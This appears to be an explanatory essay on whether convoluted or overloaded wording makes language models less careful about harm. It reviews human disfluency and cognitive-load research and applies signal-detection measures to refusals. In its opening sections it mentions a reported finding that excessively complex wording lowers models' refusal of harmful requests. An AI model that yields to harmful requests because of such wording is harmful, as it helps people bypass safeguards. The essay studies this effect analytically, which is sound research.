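# Does disfluent or overloaded input make language models reason less carefully about harm?

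## What is being asked, and what would count as less careful?

In 2025 researchers reported that large language models refuse fewer harmful requests when the wording is excessively complex. A natural explanation is that complex wording takes up effort a model would otherwise spend on noticing the harm. But psychologists once claimed nearly the opposite about people, that hard-to-read text makes them think harder. We need to define "hard" and "careful" before using either idea to explain a model's behavior.

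### Prompts, training and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes a reply by predicting one token at a time, adding each to the sequence before predicting the next. The text it starts from is the prompt. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, uses "prompt" for everything in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. So a prompt includes the user's request and often a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company running the chatbot puts before the user's words.

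*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) briefly describes the stages in which developers build such a model. Pre-training gives the model broad abilities. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then teaches it to follow instructions. After that, people rank samples of its output, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide further training. Safety training is the part of the later stages that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Rewarding the right reply does not by itself determine how the model arrives at it, which is the source of much of the disagreement about hard text.

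A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and an over-refusal wrongly declines a harmless one. Most refusals are easy to spot. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, 90% were explicit and only about 3% opened with an explanation to soften the refusal. Replies that neither refuse nor comply are harder to classify. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted replies into six kinds, including requests for clarification and "safe help", where the model offers a harmless alternative. A human rater who checked 105 of these replies agreed with the automatic labels on 69%, and most of the disagreements involved safe help.

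Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the final answer. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, is available only with this "thinking" switched on. A trace is an obvious place to look for care, though a model can also write reasoning that does not affect its decision.

### Four things that "hard text" can mean

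Take a harmless question, how to store leftover paint safely, in four wordings:

- Plain: "How should I store leftover paint safely?"
- Nested clauses: "In what way should the paint which I have, and which is what was left over, be stored, if the way in which it is stored is to be safe?"
- Jargon: "Which storage protocol de-risks residual architectural coatings?"
- Padding: "Hello, and I hope your day is going well. How should I store leftover paint safely? There is no real hurry with this, and thank you very much in advance."

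Psychologists would call some of these disfluent. In *Fluency shapes evaluations*, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) describe fluency as how easy or difficult mental processing feels. From here on, disfluency means difficulty that comes from a text's presentation, not its content.

Perceptual disfluency comes from how text looks. None of the four wordings has it, but the plain one would if someone printed it in a cramped, pale grey font. Most studies of people used this kind of difficulty. It has no counterpart in a typed prompt, because the tokens are the same whatever font the user sees, though it may have one when a model reads a photograph of a page. That is reason enough to be cautious about applying results about fonts to chatbots.

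Linguistic disfluency comes from wording, and it does reach the model. The nested version has it because of its tangled syntax, and the jargon version because of its specialised terms. Tangled syntax is fairly easy to measure. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) counts clauses and measures the depth of the parse tree, the branching diagram of a sentence's grammar. Specialised terms tend to split into several tokens, as Barolo explains, and models do worse on them.

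Extraneous load depends on both the text and its reader. The term comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (2026), an experimental study of students, distinguishes the intrinsic load of a task from the extraneous load of its design. Intrinsic load is low when the parts of a task stand alone, as in learning foreign vocabulary, and high when they depend on one another, as in learning grammar. It also falls as the learner's knowledge grows. Extraneous load is the extra demand that bad presentation adds. The jargon version of the paint question might add none for a coatings chemist but leave a weekend decorator unable to follow it. A reader is overloaded when the extra demand is large enough to lower performance.

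Length can add load even when no single sentence is disfluent. In the padded version, every sentence is simple and the question is worded exactly as in the plain version, but a reader still has to find it. The same study of students lists excessive length, along with convoluted structure, as something that can turn simple material into material a learner must hold in mind all at once.

The plain and jargon versions have seven words each, while the nested and padded versions have thirty each. If a model handles the nested version worse than the plain one, the cause could be the syntax or the extra twenty-three words. Comparing the nested version with the padded one comes much closer to isolating the syntax. Researchers need matched texts like these, which ask for the same thing and differ in one feature of presentation. They are harder to write than they look, since even the two seven-word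 versions may differ in token count.

### More thought, or less room for it?

*Disfluency Meets Cognitive Load in Multimedia Learning* (Eitel, Kühl and colleagues, 2014) compares two competing psychological accounts that also underlie most speculation about language models.

According to disfluency theory, which goes back to work by Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in 2007, people reason better when text is hard to read because the task feels difficult. They take that feeling as a cue that a quick answer may be wrong, so they switch from fast, intuitive processing ("System 1") to slow, analytic processing ("System 2"). *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* points out that only the surface of the text has changed. The problem is no harder, and the benefit comes from the reader's impression that it is. The font experiments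 that made this idea famous have mostly failed to replicate.

Cognitive load theory implies the opposite. Deciphering badly presented material takes up working memory that would otherwise go to understanding the content, so performance should fall. Eitel and colleagues note that the theory's founders had not explicitly said this about legibility. It is a fairly direct inference from the theory.

Both could be right. *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* starts from the hypothesis that readers of simple material have enough spare capacity to respond to the extra demand with effort, while readers of complex material do not. *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* focuses instead on the degree of disfluency, with strong disfluency adding load and mild disfluency sometimes helping. Either explanation is plausible, but a theory that difficulty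 helps up to some point and hurts beyond it can fit almost any result unless the researcher specifies that point in advance.

Neither theory was developed for machines, and both change when applied to them. Disfluency theory seems to need a reader who feels the difficulty. It may still apply to models, since Winkielman and colleagues allow for "unfelt" fluency, where an organism monitors its own processing without consciously experiencing ease or effort. For a model, the equivalent claim would be that something in its processing registers difficulty and changes what it does next. Load theory has a different problem, which is that short prompts don't fill the space a model has for input. By Barolo's account, GPT-5, a 2025 model, could already take 400,000 tokens, and a thirty-word question about paint uses very little of that space. "Overload" in a short prompt therefore has to mean that the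 model extracts or uses the meaning less accurately, and that claim would need testing.

### Putting a number on "careful"

A careful model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so we need two rates to measure carefulness. H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. H alone is not enough, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect H but be useless.

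Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study judgments made on uncertain evidence, turns the two rates into two more informative numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the picture behind them. Each case supplies some amount of evidence, and the judge acts when the evidence passes a threshold. For refusals, the evidence is evidence of harm. Harmful requests supply more of it on average than harmless ones, but the two bell curves overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the curves in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is where the cut-off sits relative to the midpoint between them:

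d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A higher d′ means better separation of harmful from harmless. A higher c means a model slower to refuse. (In signal detection a positive c counts as "conservative", which is awkward here, since a conservative model in this sense is one that refuses less.)

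Suppose a model refuses 90 of every 100 harmful requests and 10 of every 100 harmless ones when they are written in plain text. We then rewrite all the requests in a harder style and consider two possible outcomes, A and B.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Hard text, outcome A | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Hard text, outcome B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |

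For outcome A, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.02) is −2.054, so d′ is 2.58, almost unchanged. For outcome B, z(0.30) is −0.524 and d′ drops to 1.05. Refusals of harmful requests fall by twenty points in both outcomes, so anyone who tested only harmful requests would see no difference between A and B. In A, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well as before but is more willing to answer both, while in B it has become worse at distinguishing them. d′ also determines how often a randomly chosen harmful request shows more evidence of harm than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is about 97% of the time on plain text and in outcome A, but 77% in outcome B.

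Thirty harmful requests in a hundred get through under either outcome, so outcome A is no better for victims than outcome B. But only outcome B would support the claim that hard text makes a model judge harm less well. The two psychological predictions can also be stated in terms of d′. If difficulty prompts more careful thought, d′ should rise, and if difficulty uses up capacity, d′ should fall. Neither prediction, as it stands, covers c.

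The threshold can move on its own. Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt across 13 models. As the instructions went from vague to explicit, and then to explicit with a default for uncertain cases, mean c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36. Mean d′ went from 2.36 to 2.35 to 2.41, a change too small to separate from chance. Clearer instructions made the models refuse more without making them reliably better at telling requests apart. The experiment did not vary the difficulty of the requests, so it leaves open the question about hard text, but it shows that a refusal rate alone can be badly misleading.

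Developers do publish results for both harmful and benign requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests and recorded harmless responses to 94.67% of them with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt of its consumer site. Refusals of benign requests also rose, from 0% to 0.34%. These figures do not convert directly into d′, because Anthropic's "harmless response" includes safe redirection, so its rate is not quite H, and because z is minus infinity when a rate is exactly 0%. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid extreme rates by adding half a refusal to each count and one request to each total.

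Hard text can lower H even when the model's reply helps nobody do harm. A model that receives the nested paint question may reasonably ask what the user means. If the request were harmful, that reply would count as a non-refusal. So would an answer to some other question from a model that misread the request. The value of d′ also depends on which requests are in the test, so both versions must use the same ones. The formulas assume that the two curves have equal spread. If they do not, a shift in threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination.

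Even a perfect measurement of d′ and c would leave out part of what people mean by "careful". A filter that matched requests against a list of forbidden words could reach a d′ of 2.56 without any thinking, if the harmful requests in the test happened to contain those words. A model could also recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway, which is why Gupta and Tanwisuth say that their analysis does not directly measure recognition of harm. Deliberation means reasoning that can change the decision. To detect it, a researcher has to alter or remove the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. A drop in d′ on hard text would therefore be good evidence of worse judgment but much weaker evidence of less deliberation, since the model may not have been deliberating on the plain text either.

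## Does hard-to-read text make people reason more carefully?

Disfluency theory predicts that hard-to-read text makes people reason more carefully. According to the theory, readers mistake the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem itself, so they trust the first answer that comes to mind a little less and go back to check it. Researchers can test each of these steps separately.

A hard font should therefore lower people's confidence, slow them down and help them answer more questions correctly. Slower answers alone would be weak evidence of more careful reasoning, since grey print takes longer to read anyway.

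### Forty students at Princeton

Most of the theory's fame comes from one small experiment that Adam Alter and colleagues published in 2007. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) quote its method in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, which reports their own attempts to repeat it. Alter's team gave 40 Princeton undergraduates the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short math problems. Half the students got the test in black 12-point type and half in small, pale grey italics.

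Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Psychologists use the test to measure whether people check their answers, because anyone who checks can see that ten cents is wrong.

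Students who read the grey type solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read the black type. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations (d = 0.71), which is large for a change of font. Meyer and colleagues counted citations of the result in more than 133 academic articles and three bestselling books, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Meyer and colleagues then pooled the original experiment with 16 others, three that Valerie Thompson and colleagues had published in 2013 and 13 new ones. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 problems in a normal font and 1.42 in a hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment found a significant improvement. One online experiment supplied about 70% of the participants, but the conclusion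 is the same if each experiment is weighted equally. The results varied between experiments no more than chance would predict, so there is little reason to look for special conditions under which the font helps.

The original effect came from a single problem. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is five minutes, but 100 is tempting. Sixteen of the 20 students with grey type got this right, compared with four of the 20 with black type. On the other two problems, the grey type made no difference or was slightly worse. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, about half solved the widget problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the black-type group had solved it at that rate, the original p-value would have been 0.36 instead of 0.03. The grey-type group was as far above that rate as the black-type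 group was below it, so chance probably raised one group's score and lowered the other's.

A hard-to-read font can also change who takes part. When experimenters approach people in public, the least motivated may hand back a page printed in a hard font, leaving a more motivated group in that condition. Meyer and colleagues raise this possibility about the five experiments that recruited people in public places, including the Princeton experiment. In those five, scores were slightly but not significantly higher with the hard font.

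### Does it work for people who can solve the problems?

Alter, Oppenheimer and Nicholas Epley replied to Thompson's results in 2013. They argued that a hard font does prompt analytic thinking, but that this helps only people who are able to solve the problem. A little more time on the widget problem, for example, would not help someone who lacks that ability. Meyer and colleagues accepted this reasoning and looked for a benefit among people who have it.

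The hard font showed no benefit even among more able people. Yale undergraduates averaged 2.16 in the normal font and 2.09 in the hard one. About 5,100 participants also took part of Raven's Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning, and the font made no difference at any level of Raven's score. The spread of scores was also nearly identical in the two fonts, whereas the hard font would have produced a wider spread if only able people gained from it.

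In their best test, the experimenters waited until more than 5,000 people had finished the problems, then told them that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. After this hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, which showed that they had the ability. Before the hint, these people had averaged 2.46 in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard-to-read one. This result is difficult for the proponents to answer because these are the people their reply describes.

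Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, used a verbal version of the test, with trick problems that need no arithmetic, and again found no benefit from a hard-to-read font. But a plain instruction to pay attention and reflect raised the solution rate substantially. So people could do better on these problems by taking more care, but the font did not make them take it. Their updated meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the math problems put the font's effect at −0.01 standard deviations.

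### Slower, but no less confident

Hard-to-read fonts slow people down. In the four experiments that recorded time, people typically took 53 seconds with a hard-to-read font and 50 with a normal one. Meyer and colleagues point out that people could have spent the extra three seconds reading, or even wondering about the font.

Other measures are evidence against the idea that hard-to-read text makes people think more deeply. Thompson and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, and a hard-to-read font did not lower it. This is a serious problem for the theory, which holds that lower confidence prompts people to check their answers. A 2014 student thesis also found no change in pupil size, which tends to grow when people concentrate. Meyer and colleagues allow that people may have used the extra time to justify their first answer rather than question it. That would be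 reasoning without deliberation, but it should still have widened their pupils.

The hard font slowed down only the people with the highest Raven's scores. This gives proponents some support, because it is roughly what one would expect if a hard font made able people think more. But those people's answers did not improve, and Meyer and colleagues say they are unsure how to interpret the slowdown.

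Thompson's own work suggests why the font might not matter. It separates how easily people read a question from how easily an answer comes to mind. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking*, which builds on this work, describes how a quick, easy answer feels right and so makes further thought seem unnecessary. *INSTINCT VS REASON*, a conference abstract, calls this feeling the "Feeling of Rightness" and proposes that it determines how likely people are to start thinking analytically. Grey print may slow someone's reading of the bat-and-ball problem by a second or two, but "ten cents" presumably comes to mind just as quickly once they have read it.

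### Logic, framing and football

Alter's team also reported that a hard-to-read font helps people judge syllogisms, short arguments in which a believable conclusion can hide bad logic. "All birds lay eggs; penguins lay eggs; therefore penguins are birds" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because other animals, such as tortoises, also lay eggs. The effect was 0.64 standard deviations, but Meyer and colleagues note that it rested on two syllogisms. Alter's team had left out four similar ones that did not show the effect, on the grounds that the scores were too close to the top or bottom of the scale.

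Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments across many samples, reran the syllogism experiment in 2018. *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, reports the result as d = −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.01. Even the upper end of that interval is a tiny fraction of the original effect. Meyer and colleagues list five smaller replication attempts, four of which failed.

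The evidence on framing is less one-sided. People choose a certain outcome over a gamble more often when a description counts the lives saved than when it counts the lives lost, even though the outcomes are the same. If hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully, the wording should sway them less. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, found no reliable sign of this among 158 students in a laboratory or 271 people online. They then registered their prediction and analysis before running a larger online experiment with 732 people. In a scenario about a disease outbreak, the share of people choosing the certain option differed between the two descriptions by 32 percentage points in the easy font and 20 points in the hard font. The reduction was significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted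 direction.

This result is only weak evidence that a hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect. Korn and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two models account for the data while penalizing the more complicated one. For the 732 people, these favor by about six to one a model in which the font does not change the framing effect. When they pooled all three experiments, the reduction disappeared. Among the 271 people online, the gap on the same scenario instead grew from 8 points to 28 with the hard font.

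Korn and colleagues suggest that a warning explains that reversal. They had told those 271 people, and nobody else, that the font might be hard to read. Someone who knows why the reading feels difficult has no reason to attribute the difficulty to the problem itself. This explanation fits the theory, and the statistical test that includes the warning supports it, but they thought of it after seeing the results. Confirming it would take an experiment that warns a random half of the participants.

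Hard-to-read fonts have a similarly small effect on football betting. Bettors tend to back the favorite even when the terms of the bet cancel out the favorite's advantage, and an earlier experiment found that a hard-to-read font weakened this habit. Meyer and Frederick repeated the experiment with about 12,400 responses, and 61.5% backed the favorite in the normal font, compared with 60.0% in the hard-to-read one. Slower answers accounted for part of the drop, which suggests some reflection, but a few more people answering at random could also produce a drop that small. The drop disappeared when the experimenters asked which team people would back rather than whether they would back the favorite.

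### Difficulty has no fixed meaning

The 2025 review by Winkielman and colleagues is mainly about judgments such as liking and trust, but it helps explain why these effects are so fragile. They argue that what a feeling of difficulty means to people depends on how they interpret it. In one experiment they describe, participants recalled either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. The researchers led some participants to believe that childhood memories are hard to retrieve when nothing bad happened, and these participants described their childhoods as happier after the harder task. The result reversed for participants who were led to believe the opposite.

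Expectations matter too. Winkielman and colleagues cite research in which a word seemed familiar because it was easier to process than people had expected, however easy or hard it was in absolute terms. Difficulty also depends on the task. An androgynous face is easy to process when people only have to detect a face, but hard when they have to classify it as male or female.

A person who receives a page of grey italics might blame the difficulty of reading it on the problem itself, the print quality, or the experimenter's choice of font. Only the first explanation would lead to more careful reasoning in the way Alter's team proposed. Allowing for these different explanations makes disfluency theory more realistic but harder to test, because its defenders can attribute almost any null result to readers who explained the difficulty some other way. To test the theory, researchers would need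 to measure or control how readers explain the difficulty.

### Remembering hard-to-read text

In 2015 Meyer and colleagues thought hard-to-read fonts might still help memory, presumably because people read the words more slowly. The idea had become popular after a 2011 study in which hard fonts improved recall in a laboratory and in high school classes.

Larger reviews have been discouraging. In *The presence of images does not moderate the disfluency effect*, Berezner and Gorbunova (2023) summarize the main one, *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie et al., 2018). It combined 39 experiments with 3,135 participants and found no benefit from hard-to-read text, either overall or under particular conditions, such as when learners already knew something about the subject. Berezner and Gorbunova also ran two experiments, with 144 and 142 people, and again the font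 made no difference.

The most publicized failure is Sans Forgetica, a typeface with gaps in its letters that its designers promoted as a memory aid. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* (Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, 2020) found no memory benefit from the typeface. *Perceptual Disfluency and Recognition Memory*, a more recent review and set of experiments, lists five other papers that also found none.

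Hard-to-read text does seem to have some benefit under narrow conditions. *Perceptual Disfluency and Recognition Memory* describes experiments in which people remembered words in legible handwriting better than words in print, while very messy handwriting did not help. The benefit is also more reliable when people do not expect a memory test, perhaps because those who expect one already process every word deeply. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (2025) describes blurring words as sometimes helpful, though the mechanism is unclear. In two learning experiments, Beege, Mengelkamp and colleagues (2025) found that an illegible font improved results only for simple material and did not make students better at judging their own learning.

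Better memory for hard-to-read text would not show that people reason more carefully. According to one explanation, readers rely more on their knowledge of words and meanings to identify a blurred word, and this extra activity strengthens the memory. That happens before they start reasoning about a problem.

### Moses, Noah and the trick question

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, most people answer two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Deciding whether to answer such a question is the closest thing in this literature to a refusal decision, because a careful person should decline to answer it while still answering ordinary questions.

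In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) gave people a trick question and a normal one, printed either in plain black Arial or in a grey script font. The normal question was "Which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks, and pocket knives?" They warned people that some questions might have no correct answer, and told them to write "can't say" for those and "don't know" if they did not know. The first experiment had 32 students. The second had another 60 participants, and its trick question asked what had swallowed Joshua, although the biblical figure who was swallowed was Jonah.

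The hard font reduced wrong answers about Moses from 88% to 53%, and about Joshua from 47% to 23%. It also reduced correct answers to the normal question, from 88% to 53% in the first experiment and from 63% to 50% in the second, where the drop was not significant. Adding the two experiments together gives these counts:

| Answer | Easy font (47 people) | Hard font (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trick question** | | |
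| "Two", "whale" or "fish" (wrong) | 29 | 15 |
| "Can't say" (right) | 8 | 18 |
| "Don't know" | 10 | 12 |
| **Normal question** | | |
| Switzerland (right) | 34 | 23 |
| "Can't say" | 0 | 0 |
| "Don't know" | 7 | 14 |
| Another country | 6 | 8 |

Whether the hard font made people better at telling trick questions from normal ones depends on what counts as declining to answer. If only "can't say" counts, the font seems to have helped, because people gave that answer more often to trick questions and never to the normal Swiss question. But the result is hard to interpret because nothing about the Swiss question looks wrong. People could have become much more willing to call questions faulty and still never have said so about that one.

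Alternatively, we can count every answer other than the obvious one. With the hard-to-read font, the share of people giving such answers rose from 38% to 67% on trick questions and from 28% to 49% on the normal question. Measured this way, the font mostly lowered people's threshold for departing from the obvious answer (c fell from 0.45 to −0.20). Their ability to tell the trick questions from the normal one barely changed (d′ rose from 0.30 to 0.46, a difference well within chance for 92 people).

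Song and Schwarz favor an explanation close to general hesitation. They argue that people trust their first association when text is easy to read, because it feels familiar, and trust it less when text is hard to read. This doubt helps when the first association is wrong but hurts when it is right. They also use the normal question to reject a simpler explanation, that people pay closer attention to words in a difficult font. Closer attention might help people notice that Moses is the wrong man, but it should not make them less sure that the answer to the normal question is Switzerland.

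If a language model reacted to hard text in the same way, it would refuse more requests of every kind. But researchers reported in 2025 that models refused fewer harmful requests when the text was hard to read.

The effect in humans may not be real, however. Meyer and Frederick put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for Fourth of July fireworks in Boston in 2012. In the normal font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% in the hard font, a difference that chance could easily produce. "Zero", a defensible answer, was equally common in both. Their test was much larger than the original, but it left out the warning about faulty questions, and a hard font may help only people who are already looking for a trick.

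A class at the University of California, San Diego, kept the warning when it repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. Monteiro (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, reports that the hard-to-read font reduced the illusion from 92% to 69%, with no drop in correct answers to the normal question. That pattern would mean that people got better at telling the two questions apart, which would count against Song and Schwarz's explanation of their own result. But the difference amounts to five people. The team's other report, by Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) under the same title, adds that the software failed to record which font each person saw, so the students had to rely on participants to identify it and then entered all the data by hand.

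One normal question per person is also too few to measure how often a hard-to-read font makes people doubt normal questions. Allen and colleagues suggest mixing several trick questions into a set of 20 or 30, which would let researchers measure both kinds of mistake in the same people.

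## Do difficulty and mental load change how people judge harm or accept requests?

Most problems in the font experiments have a right answer, but judgments of harm and decisions about giving to charity often don't. Researchers can therefore find that difficulty changes people's answers without learning whether it improves them. They have printed stories about wrongdoing in hard-to-read fonts, made people memorize digits while deciding whether to sacrifice a life, and distracted people while trying to persuade them. The persuasion experiments are the most similar to a model receiving an overloaded request.

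### Does a hard font make wrongdoing look worse?

The idea that a font can affect moral judgment goes back to an experiment by Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*. People read stories about wrongdoing, such as a family eating its dead dog, some in an easy font and some in a hard one. The experiment tested whether it mattered that a story was easier or harder to read than the ones before it. People rated violations as less wrong when the reading became unexpectedly easy than when it became unexpectedly hard. Laham and colleagues argued that easy reading feels pleasant and that some of this feeling affects how people judge the act. If so, hard text makes people judge more harshly without making them think more.

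Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, did not find this effect in any of five later studies with 694 people in total. The studies varied the background behind the text, the font or the spaces between words. People's emotional reactions to the stories did strongly affect their ratings, so the ratings were not simply insensitive. But the studies averaged about 140 people each and could have missed a slight effect.

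A second experiment used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. Psychologists call an answer "utilitarian" if it accepts the harm for the better total outcome, and "deontological" if it rejects the harm because such acts are wrong in themselves. Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, expected a hard-to-read font to prompt analytic thinking and therefore more utilitarian answers. They asked 51 psychology students in Granada to rate, from 1 to 6, the appropriateness of acts such as smothering a crying baby whose noise would give away a group in hiding. The average rating was 3.29 in pale grey italics and 3.01 in a normal font.

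The whole difference came from the 26 students who read the hard font first. They averaged 3.61 in the hard font and 3.06 in the easy one, while the other 25 averaged 2.96 in both. When Spears and colleagues compared only the first set of dilemmas each student read, the average was still higher in the hard font (p = 0.05). This evidence is weak because it comes from 51 people who each answered two moral dilemmas per font. The hard font also did not reliably slow their reading. Spears and colleagues use this to rule out extra reading time as the explanation, but it also fits poorly with their own explanation, analytic thinking, which should take time. The students may have done that thinking on the next screen, where the question appeared.

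Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022) ran the largest of these projects, *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, which included three experiments with 1,681 people in total. In the first, 470 people in Algeria and France rated corporate behavior from 1 (not ethical at all) to 7 (very ethical). Wrongdoing averaged 2.49 in a hard-to-read script font and 2.13 in plain Arial, so the hard font made people more lenient. In the second, 503 people read online about a carmaker. When the company had broken environmental rules, it scored 2.29 in the hard font and 1.81 in the easy one. When it had won environmental awards, it scored 5.98 and 6.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third, with 708 people, the leniency appeared only among those who think that right and wrong depend on the situation.

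Grolleau and colleagues believe that the hard font made people deliberate, which brought to mind mitigating factors such as a company's need to stay competitive and protect jobs. Participants in the second experiment reported how hard they had thought, but by the published estimates, these reports account for only about a seventh of the font's effect.

Another explanation fits the results nearly as well. Some people may have given up on the script font and answered near the middle of the scale, which would raise the ratings of bad companies and lower those of good ones. The ratings did move in those directions. The rise was larger than the fall, but in the second experiment chance could explain the difference (p = 0.11). Whatever the cause, the gap between the good and the bad carmaker shrank from 4.29 points to 3.69. Unless the ratings also became less scattered, the script font made people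 worse at telling the two apart.

| Experiments | What people judged | Effect of harder text |
|---|---|---|
| Laham and colleagues | Other people's violations | Harsher |
| Nadarevic and Kroneisen | Other people's violations | No reliable change |
| Spears and colleagues | Killing one person to save others | More accepting, if the hard font came first |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Corporate wrongdoing | More lenient |

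These results don't show a consistent direction, partly because some tasks ask people to condemn a stranger and others ask what they would do themselves. The bigger problem is that researchers have a theory for either outcome. They can attribute harsher judgments to the unpleasantness of reading hard text, and more lenient ones to the extra thought it prompts. Nobody has shown how to predict which effect will be stronger in a new experiment.

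All four projects varied only how the text looked. Reading in a foreign language is a closer match to a typed prompt, because the difficulty lies in the words. Several studies reported that people give more utilitarian answers to dilemmas in a foreign language, but two pre-registered studies in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) had inconsistent results. Some researchers think that the effect, where it appears, occurs because a foreign language dulls the emotional force of a dilemma, not because it makes people think harder.

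### What mental load should do to moral judgment

Experiments on mental load usually give people a second task instead of changing the text. The second task should use up the same working memory as extraneous load, though it isn't extraneous load in the strict sense. Everyone also reads the same words, so researchers don't have to match different versions of the text.

Most of this work tests the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues developed starting in 2001. They began with two versions of a puzzle about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In the switch dilemma, you can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but far more people accept diverting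 the trolley than pushing the stranger. According to the theory, the thought of pushing someone triggers a fast emotional response against it, and people need slow, effortful reasoning to override that response and save the five.

In their critical review *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) draw two predictions from the theory. When a dilemma provokes the emotional response, utilitarian answers should take longer than deontological ones. Mental load should make utilitarian answers slower and less common without affecting deontological answers.

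Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested the second prediction in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*. Participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding to every 5. According to *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), this load slowed utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds and did not slow the others. But the 82 participants gave just as many utilitarian answers with the digit task as without it.

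The "interference" in the title of Greene's paper was a delay in reaching the same decisions. A judge who takes three quarters of a second longer to refuse the same requests has not become less careful in any way that affects a victim. Response times also don't clearly show what kind of thinking took place. Tinghög and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Baron and others in which utilitarian answers were slower only where they were also less common. When the two answers were equally common, they took equally long, which suggests that people take longer when they are undecided.

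### Do busy people accept less harm, or more?

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone answered four dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge. In the time-pressure part, 1,102 people had to either answer within 35 seconds or wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that chance could explain. On the footbridge dilemma, 25% of the hurried group were willing to push the man, compared with 15% of the delayed group, even though the theory predicts the clearest drop in utilitarian answers under pressure there.

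The mental load part was smaller, with 311 Swedish students. Those under load gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the rest. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but this one too could be due to chance. Load made a significant difference on only one dilemma, about diverting poisonous fumes from three hospital patients to one (69% against 80%).

This null result is weaker evidence than the total of 1,413 suggests. Some of the 311 students did their tiring task before the dilemmas, not during them. They had to ignore words on a video for seven minutes, and hardly found this more draining than the control group did. The others had to hold a seven-digit number in mind, which was clearly harder. With 311 people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

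Other experiments have had conflicting results. Some researchers found fewer utilitarian choices when people had to memorize a complicated pattern of dots. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, used a similar task and found more. In their first study, 97 students decided whether to kill one person to save five. Those memorizing a hard pattern chose to kill 71% of the time, compared with 57% for those memorizing an easy one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with attention to spare dwell on their own responsibility for the death, and that load interrupts this. If so, the extra utilitarian answers reflect less thought, the reverse of Greene's interpretation.

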